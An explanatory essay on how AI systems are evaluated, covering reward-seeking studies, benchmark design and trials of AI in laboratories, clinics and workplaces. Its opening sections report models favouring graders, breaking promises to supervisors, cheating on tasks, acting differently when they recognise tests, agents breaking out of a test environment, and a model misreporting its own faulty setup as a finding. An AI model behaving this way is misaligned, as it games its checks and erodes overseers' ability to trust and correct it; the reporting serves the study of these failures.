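A system might learn a general tendency to work out what the evaluator rewards and provide it. AI researchers call this tendency *reward-seeking*, and they call an evaluator used in training a *grader*. Closing loopholes one at a time doesn't account for reward-seeking, because it assumes that a system learns one trick at a time.

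It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the right thing, a system that tries to please the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do the job. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a harmless style of code, *f*, and users prefer the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

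gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers it) − (rate of *f* when users prefer it).

If a model uses the style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap. The test needs the grader's and users' preferences to conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users share it.

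The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict in the documents was between users and the company's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same thing happened in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar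 pattern in a test that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports.

The 9% may be somewhat reassuring, since it means even the late version kept its word when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But its honesty then depends on that belief, so it may not last where nobody is grading.

The study is limited because the tested versions never reached the public and nearly all the tests involved programming. The invented documents may also have favoured one side in a way the researchers didn't notice. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified which of the three each model was trained to please. They also tested a model that another laboratory had trained to cheat, whose average gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

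Work at Anthropic suggests that the tendency to cheat can be confined to graded settings. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed tasks they could find. It cheated readily but refused to help with a terrorist plot as reliably as the ordinary model, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader plainly visible.

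### Whether more varied training makes it worse

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during training. It predicts that if developers divide the same amount of computing among more kinds of task, training will favour strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking.

Suppose every success makes the strategy behind it 1% more common, and training produces 1,000 successes. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind of task can grow as much as a general habit of pleasing the grader. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick has 10 successes and becomes about 10% more common. The general habit can benefit from all 1,000 and grow about 21,000-fold, so it could start ten thousand times rarer than the tricks and still overtake them. *Physics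 of RL* uses a similar simple model and finds that even a very rare tendency to seek reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough.

When an AI system trains in many environments, the pressure that favours general skills would also favour reward-seeking. This is awkward for developers, who want variety because it should teach skills that work in new environments. Many people hope this will extend AI from programming to office and laboratory work.

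The prediction doesn't settle which general habit training will produce, because trying to do what the user wants also works everywhere, and variety should favour that too. The two habits earn different scores only where the grader is wrong. If 5% of tasks reward the wrong thing, a system that seeks reward does better on those and equally well on the rest. Adding more tasks of the same quality doesn't remove that advantage, so developers may gain more from repairing faulty graders than from building new environments. Even perfect graders might not remove reward-seeking, since training would then reward both habits equally. Højmark and colleagues make this point about adding more kinds of task.

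This is not yet established. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task with the same computing power, then measure the gap in each.

Recent models cheat less in the open. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published a test of 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, while IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The low rates are good news for users, but at 0.8% an agent that meets 1,000 opportunities to cheat a day would still cheat eight times. The low rates also don't show why an agent refrained from cheating. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a test of reward-seeking and chose what the user preferred because they expected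 graders to reward that choice.

### Design rules and their costs

Tests should be kept hidden. Public problems end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, so Cognition doesn't plan to publish its tasks. But outsiders can't check hidden tasks. Epoch AI was able to review SWE-bench Verified, which it labels "Flawed", because the problems are public. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, it labels that benchmark "Not enough info". Hidden tests should also check only what a competent person could infer from the instructions. Otherwise they end up testing whether the solver can guess function names.

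An evaluator should use several scores that fail for different reasons. A test suite and a readability judge probably have few errors in common, whereas all six measures in the second Virtual Cell Challenge relied on the same kind of experiment. Requiring a system to pass every check means that more good work fails. If each of ten checks wrongly rejects 3% of good changes, and they err independently, about 26% of good changes will fail at least one.

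The system being scored shouldn't be able to access the scorer. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an AI system that searched for faster programs for graphics chips, but some of its best results were false. The evaluator had left correct answers in the chip's memory, where a candidate program could copy them without calculating anything. Sakana made the evaluator more robust and revised its claims. Coding benchmarks have had a similar weakness, because a project's stored history can contain the fix the system is supposed to write. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding that history until scoring begins and blocking access to GitHub, the website where the projects publish their code. Blocking GitHub makes the test less realistic, though, because human developers use it every day.

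Strong agents may not respect such barriers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

Finally, an evaluator needs replacing regularly. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and Cognition replaced the first FrontierCode in less than five. That first version had 150 tasks that each took 40 hours or more, for a total of at least 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person. People who can do this work are hard to hire, and a hospital or a school would struggle to pay for it even once. Replacement also makes progress harder to track. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the first version to 45.5% on its replacement, though the model hadn't got worse.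 Scoring the same models on both versions, as Cognition did, keeps the scores comparable for a while.

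## Results in laboratories and clinics

A coding benchmark whose scores can be compared shows whether models are improving at it. A hospital needs to know whether a higher-scoring model will help its patients, and researchers can only find that out by measuring what happens when people use the model.

### Written biology tests and a real laboratory

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Scores like these worried people who study biological weapons, because a model that outscores experts might let a beginner do an expert's laboratory work.

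Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked by themselves in a real laboratory, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that represent the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

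Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

This result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

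There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the group with models, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the group without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So a moderate benefit is possible, but a very large one is unlikely for these models and these users.

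The models helped most with tasks that needed step-by-step instructions, such as growing cells. They often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, mistakes an expert might have noticed. Participants with models ordered materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

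### Chatbots and medical decisions

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford made a more direct comparison by giving the same problems to models alone and to people using them. Doctors wrote the problems, ten medical scenarios ranging from a cold to a brain haemorrhage. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R) identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%.

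The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Those who used a model identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than a control group that used search engines or their own knowledge.

Accuracy therefore fell by about 60 percentage points for identifying the condition but by only 12 for choosing what to do, mainly because the models were already bad at the second task. A developer who reported only the 94.9% would have left out the more important measure, since someone with a brain haemorrhage needs to get to a hospital whether or not they can name the condition.

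University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people often didn't know what information the model needed, and that its replies mixed good and bad advice, which they couldn't tell apart. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, user error seemed to account for about half of the mistakes. One person mentioned severe stomach pain but left out its location and frequency, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones.

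In another case, two people given the same scenario both described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a bad headache. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who wrote "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. It is harder to blame the user here, because few patients would know that this choice of words mattered.

The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own pain more fully. The models are also old. OpenAI told reporters that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That addresses one cause of the failures, but showing that people now make better decisions would take another trial.

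Doctors had a similar problem despite their medical training. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they may have trusted their first diagnosis too much or asked the model too little.

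### Breast screening

Developers of screening software test it on old mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from women whose later diagnoses they know. This shows how well the software ranks images by risk, but not what will happen when radiologists use it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. The trial compared the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with one in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

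The number of cancers found at screening is still a proxy. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding one, which doctors call overdiagnosis, exposes her to treatment she didn't need. Software could raise the detection rate by finding more of these harmless cancers, but that wouldn't save any lives.

A stronger check is to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that these tend to be more aggressive and have higher mortality rates than cancers found at screening. A programme can reduce their number only by catching cancers that would otherwise have shown up soon afterwards, so finding harmless ones doesn't lower the count.

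Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that radiologists can read far fewer images without missing many more cancers, but only suggestive evidence that they will miss fewer.

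Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The rise in detection alone would have produced most of this increase, so it adds little independent confirmation. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0 would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%.

With about 53,000 women in each group, the software helped radiologists find roughly 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screenings would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and treating those earlier may help. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the extra cancers as a sign of benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That's plausible, but many harmless cancers would fit the same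 description. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Whether the newer version of the software looks better depends on which cancers developers count. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

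### Experiments on AI proposals

Protein structure prediction is probably the best example of a gain that carried over to the laboratory. Every two years, a contest called CASP asks teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. The teams can't see the answers or influence the measurements. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), an essay by the head of Google DeepMind's science programme, describes how AlphaFold 2 reached atomic-level accuracy in the 2020 contest. CASP scores each prediction by comparing it with the measured structure, which is almost exactly what biologists wanted to know.

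GNoME, another system from the same company, proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable, but Kohli says chemists still have to make and test the promising ones.

Proposed explanations and treatments are harder to score. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that generates hypotheses, has them compete in simulated debates and rates them the way chess players are rated. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent longer on each goal, but it was rating its own hypotheses. When experts ranked proposals from four AI systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

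The laboratory results were more encouraging. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and oncologists picked five from its top 30. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial in patients whose leukaemia had come back or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed it for patients who hadn't yet been treated, and tests on cells can't show whether it would help them.

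The team then tested three drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the dose needed to inhibit non-leukaemic cells. However, two of the other three types needed about five and ten times the non-leukaemic dose, so a dose high enough to inhibit them would probably do a lot of damage to other cells.

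These experiments show that some of the system's ideas were good, but not that its ratings can identify good ideas. Showing that would require testing some low-rated proposals too.

In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared an AI system's choices of drug targets for liver scarring with a scientist's. The AI picked three kinds of protein, and the scientist picked two others after reading the literature. The team tested drugs against all five on tiny lab-grown pieces of liver tissue. Drugs against two of the AI's targets reduced scarring, and drugs against the scientist's two did not. If exactly two of the five targets were going to work, though, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

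In another test, researchers at Imperial College London had already worked out by experiment how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria. Before publishing the answer, they asked Co-Scientist the same question. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA gets into new species by using tails from different viruses that infect bacteria.

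Nobody could have adjusted these experiments to suit the AI's answer. Still, the researchers chose a question they knew had a good answer, and in 2023 they had already published that such DNA takes tails from viruses. The system had to work out only the last step, which is useful but easier than starting from nothing.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems should publicly register every hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Without a register, readers who see a success can't tell how many other hypotheses failed. If a system proposes 200 drugs and each has a 5% chance of passing a cell test by luck, about ten will pass even if none of them works.

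### Drugs in patients

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small number of people, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests it on many more. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published a first count of how AI-discovered molecules had done in trials. Their success rate was 80% to 90% in Phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate, but about 40% in Phase 2, close to the usual rate.

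This pattern would make sense if AI had become good at designing safe molecules with good drug properties, but no better at choosing biological targets. The numbers are too small to establish this. Four of ten molecules succeeded in Phase 2, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The count is also out of date, and companies may have chosen easier targets for their first AI-designed drugs.

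Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has got further than most AI-designed drugs. The disease scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that Insilico used one AI system to choose the protein to block and another to design the molecule.

In an early Phase 2 trial, 71 patients received a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the scarring spreads. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that average FVC rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

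Given the two groups' margins of error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −11 to 248 millilitres, so chance alone might explain the result. The 60-milligram group also did best of the three, so luck probably contributed to its result. The effects on quality of life were largely inconclusive, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea.

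Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July and dosed the first patient on 9 September. The trial will compare the drug with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks. The main measure, according to Respiratory Therapy, is how fast FVC declines over a year. This is a surrogate endpoint for what patients want, which is to live longer and breathe more easily. Regulators have relied on it before, notably for nintedanib, which roughly halved the yearly decline. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

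Approval would show that regulators think one AI-designed drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, raises the possibility of outperforming the standard of care, but a comparison with placebo can't establish that rentosertib is better than existing drugs. Approval also wouldn't show that AI makes success more likely. More than half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 succeed, so one success would be unsurprising even if AI had contributed nothing. To judge AI's contribution, researchers need the results for every AI-designed drug, including those that companies quietly dropped.

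### Why some gains carried over

| Work | What researchers scored first | What they measured later | What came in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | Answers to written questions | Finished laboratory tasks | Beginners' judgement and manual skill |
| Medical advice | A model's answers to full scenarios | Decisions by people using the model | What people typed and which advice they followed |
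| Breast screening | Risk scores for old mammograms | Cancers found and interval cancers | Radiologists reading similar images |
| Protein structure | Predictions of known structures | Newly measured structures | Very little |
| Leukaemia drugs | The system's own ratings | Growth of leukaemia cells | Experts choosing which ideas to test |
| Rentosertib | Predictions about a protein and a molecule | Lung capacity | The rest of the human body |

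Gains carried over best where the early score measured nearly the same thing as the later test. Predicted protein structures can be checked in the same way whether or not the actual structure is already public, but a question about growing cells covers little of the work involved.

But the medical advice trial shows that the gain can disappear even when the task stays the same. The models and the public had identical scenarios and had to give the same kinds of answer. The difference was that a person now decided what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. A score is close to the outcome in this sense only if it covers the person and the model together.

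Software can also perform poorly on a narrow task with a clear outcome. Sánchez describes software that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it had only a 63% chance of ranking a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results also depend on the comparison group, because these trials measure how much a model adds to what people already had, whereas a benchmark measures the model's knowledge. The beginners without models could use the whole internet, including YouTube, and the control group in the medical trial could use search engines. A model with far more knowledge than its users could still add little to what they could find online.

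The age of the models is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the cases, because the Swedish women were screened in 2021 and 2022 with software that came out years before the chatbots in the other trials. Newer models could still do much better where those chatbots failed. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery*, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, reports that in 2022, models that got top marks on a school science exam scored below 10% when they had to carry out similar experiments in a simulator. By early 2025, the best models scored in the low 80s. However, these models acted without a user who might misunderstand them.

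User skill probably matters, but the evidence is mixed. In the biology trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, which suggests that they missed some of the available help. Yet those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, and doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Low statistical power could hide a real benefit in the biology trial, which had only nine full successes, but it can't explain a 60-point drop in the medical trial.

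A new version of the medical trial could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to the original chatbot, a current one, or a current one that has to question the user before giving advice. They could also test each model alone on the full scenarios. If people did much better with the current chatbot, the age of the models was a large part of the problem. If they improved only when the chatbot questioned them first, the models already had enough medical information and the problem was in the conversation.

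## Results in companies and public institutions

A trial of medical advice can finish in weeks, because doctors have already agreed on the right answer to each scenario. A company that gives its staff an AI model wants higher profits, which take months to appear and also depend on rivals, prices and luck. Researchers therefore measure earlier steps, such as whether a model can do a given task and whether the people who use it produce more, though a gain at one step may not lead to a gain at the next.

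### Three tests of office work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations, using detailed prompts that provide much of the framing. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into tasks, which would take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compare unlabelled work from a model and a professional. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. The best model scored 47.6% in autumn 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since built an internal version with longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

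*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Nearly all were freelance jobs, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and browser games, and half had taken the professionals more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's did. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

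Epoch AI tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, then had one attempt without help. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a round with newer models.

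| Test | Work | What counts as success | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Reports, spreadsheets, slides and other files | An expert rates the model's work at least as highly as a professional's | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many in design, video or 3D modelling | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
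| Epoch's own work | Graphics, research and data tools | It meets every criterion Epoch applies to its staff | No task passed |

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so differences between models can't explain the gap. Framing and task length probably don't explain much of it either. The freelance briefs in the Remote Labor Index also contain enough information to finish the job, and models do no worse on the projects that took people longer.

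The kind of work matters more. Freelance projects often require operating professional software and checking the result by eye or ear, which models do badly. In 2025, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI agents' freelance work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. The agents did best at audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites. When a client's brief asked for a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

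An AI judge that can't operate the software won't detect such a fake. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched people's. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help a developer choose between two models, but it would badly mislead a company deciding whether to replace its freelancers.

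The standard of success also differs, because an expert may prefer a model's report to a professional's even if both need correcting, whereas an employer needs work that someone can use. Suppose a report has to meet 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently. Its average score is 95%, but only 36% of its reports meet all 20. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test with thousands of scattered emails, messages and transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met more criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on just 3% of tasks.

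In Epoch's October round, the leading models met 65% of the criteria, and some of those they missed were very important. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an organisation that used the index to choose between them would have missed the 17-point difference on this work.

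Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues more generally that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks because they have to be quick to run and easy to score, so a model can match experts on them while its economic effects stay small. GDPval's tasks are also self-contained, although each comparison takes an expert more than an hour to score. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their usual length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

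Epoch's own test has the opposite bias. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that a model learns to do, the test will always make models look unable to do the job. Epoch also sets the standard and grades the work, and a less demanding employer might accept some of the work Epoch rejects.

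### The time it takes to check

A model doesn't have to finish a job alone to be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries a model once, checks the result and does the work from scratch whenever it isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time to check its work, *H* is the time the expert takes to do the task without the model, and *w* is the share of the model's work that is good enough. The results imply that checking takes a little over a quarter as long as doing the task.

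On a ten-hour task, GPT-5 takes about 0.1 hours, but the expert spends 2.7 hours checking its work and has to redo the task 61% of the time, which adds 6.1 hours on average. The total is 8.9 hours, 11% less than the expert would take alone. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work was good enough only one time in eight, the total is about 11.5 hours, so the expert would be faster alone. If checking still takes 2.7 hours, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% would cut the total to 4.3 hours. Almost two-thirds of that is checking, so beyond this point the firm would gain more from faster checks than from a better model.

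These figures assume that the expert catches every bad result, and they leave out the damage from serious mistakes. When experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

### More code, somewhat more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of changes merged per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid didn't rise.

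That is good evidence that the extra code wasn't unusually faulty. But a team that used to merge 100 changes a month and undo five would now merge 200 and undo ten, and someone has to find all ten. The company had also made a measure of output a target, which a developer can meet by splitting one change into two. Even code that works may not be something customers want.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

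The gap would appear even if none of the extra activity was wasted, though some of it may have been. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 64% + 36%/2.8, or about 77% of the old time, so the team produces 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team would produce only 56% more. The 36% was chosen to fit the result, not measured, but the same arithmetic applies wherever AI speeds up one step of a longer job.

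Developers' own impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they took by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them take 20% less time.

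This result is now mainly of historical interest. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI cut the time taken on tasks by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both margins of error include zero. The estimates are probably too low, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. This problem grows as a tool becomes more useful. METR thought AI was probably helping more than it had a year earlier, but it could no longer tell from its data how much, so it began to redesign the study.

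### Business advice in Kenya

AI-run shops have lost money, but nobody ran a matching shop without AI, so it is unclear how much of the loss the AI caused. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024), reports a trial in Kenya that did have a comparison group. The researchers randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners an assistant based on GPT-4, which they could ask for advice over WhatsApp, and measured both groups' revenue and profits over the following months.

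On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses were doing well before the trial gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. A struggling owner who follows generic advice to cut prices and advertise more can easily end up with lower profits.

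Expert panels scoring the advice would probably have missed this, because the same suggestions helped one owner and harmed another. The difference between stronger and weaker businesses is less certain than a result for the whole group, because each half contains only about 320 people and small firms' profits vary a lot. GPT-4 is also an old model, but an owner using a newer one would still have to decide what to do.

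AI can also help weaker workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who got an AI system that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Their employer had already decided what the job was, whereas the Kenyan owners had to work out for themselves what their business needed. The system was also trained on the company's own conversations, including those of its best agents.

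### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Public institutions rarely have anything like profit to measure, so they depend more on targets. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more officials rely on a number for decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law covers only the measure, which stops being informative, whereas *Campbell's law* also covers the damage to the work itself. If a school teaches only what the test covers, its test scores become less informative and its pupils miss their other lessons.

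Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that this can happen without any cheating. Suppose a teacher spends *t*₁ hours a week on skills that a test measures and *t*₂ hours on everything else, such as curiosity and good behaviour. The school pays a salary *s* plus a bonus *b* for each hour's worth of tested progress. If the two kinds of work are equally tiring, the teacher's benefit is

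*s* + *b* *t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *C* is the personal cost of the total hours worked.

With no bonus, the teacher works the hours a conscientious person would, say 40 a week, and has no reason to object if the school asks for an even split. With any bonus, moving an hour from untested skills (*t*₂) to tested ones (*t*₁) earns the teacher *b* for no extra effort, so *t*₂ falls to zero. A bigger bonus only makes the teacher work longer on the tested skills. If pupils benefit by √(*t*₁*t*₂), the even split gives them a benefit of 20, while a 50-hour week spent entirely on tested skills gives them zero.

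When an essential part of a job can't be measured, a plain salary may work better than any bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested splitting the work so that one person does the parts that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest without such incentives.

The model is deliberately extreme, and real teachers don't abandon all their other work for a small bonus. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested prizes for teachers in Kenyan primary schools. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams, and teachers held more exam preparation sessions but didn't come to school more often. In a larger trial in India, however, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found that bonuses for mathematics and language also raised scores in science and social studies, which earned no bonus, presumably because better reading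 helped pupils in every subject. The damage depends on whether effort on the measured part helps the unmeasured part or takes time away from it. An AI system that optimises only a score is closer to the extreme case than a teacher is, because it has no professional pride to keep it working on the unmeasured part.

### Eight minutes for an ambulance

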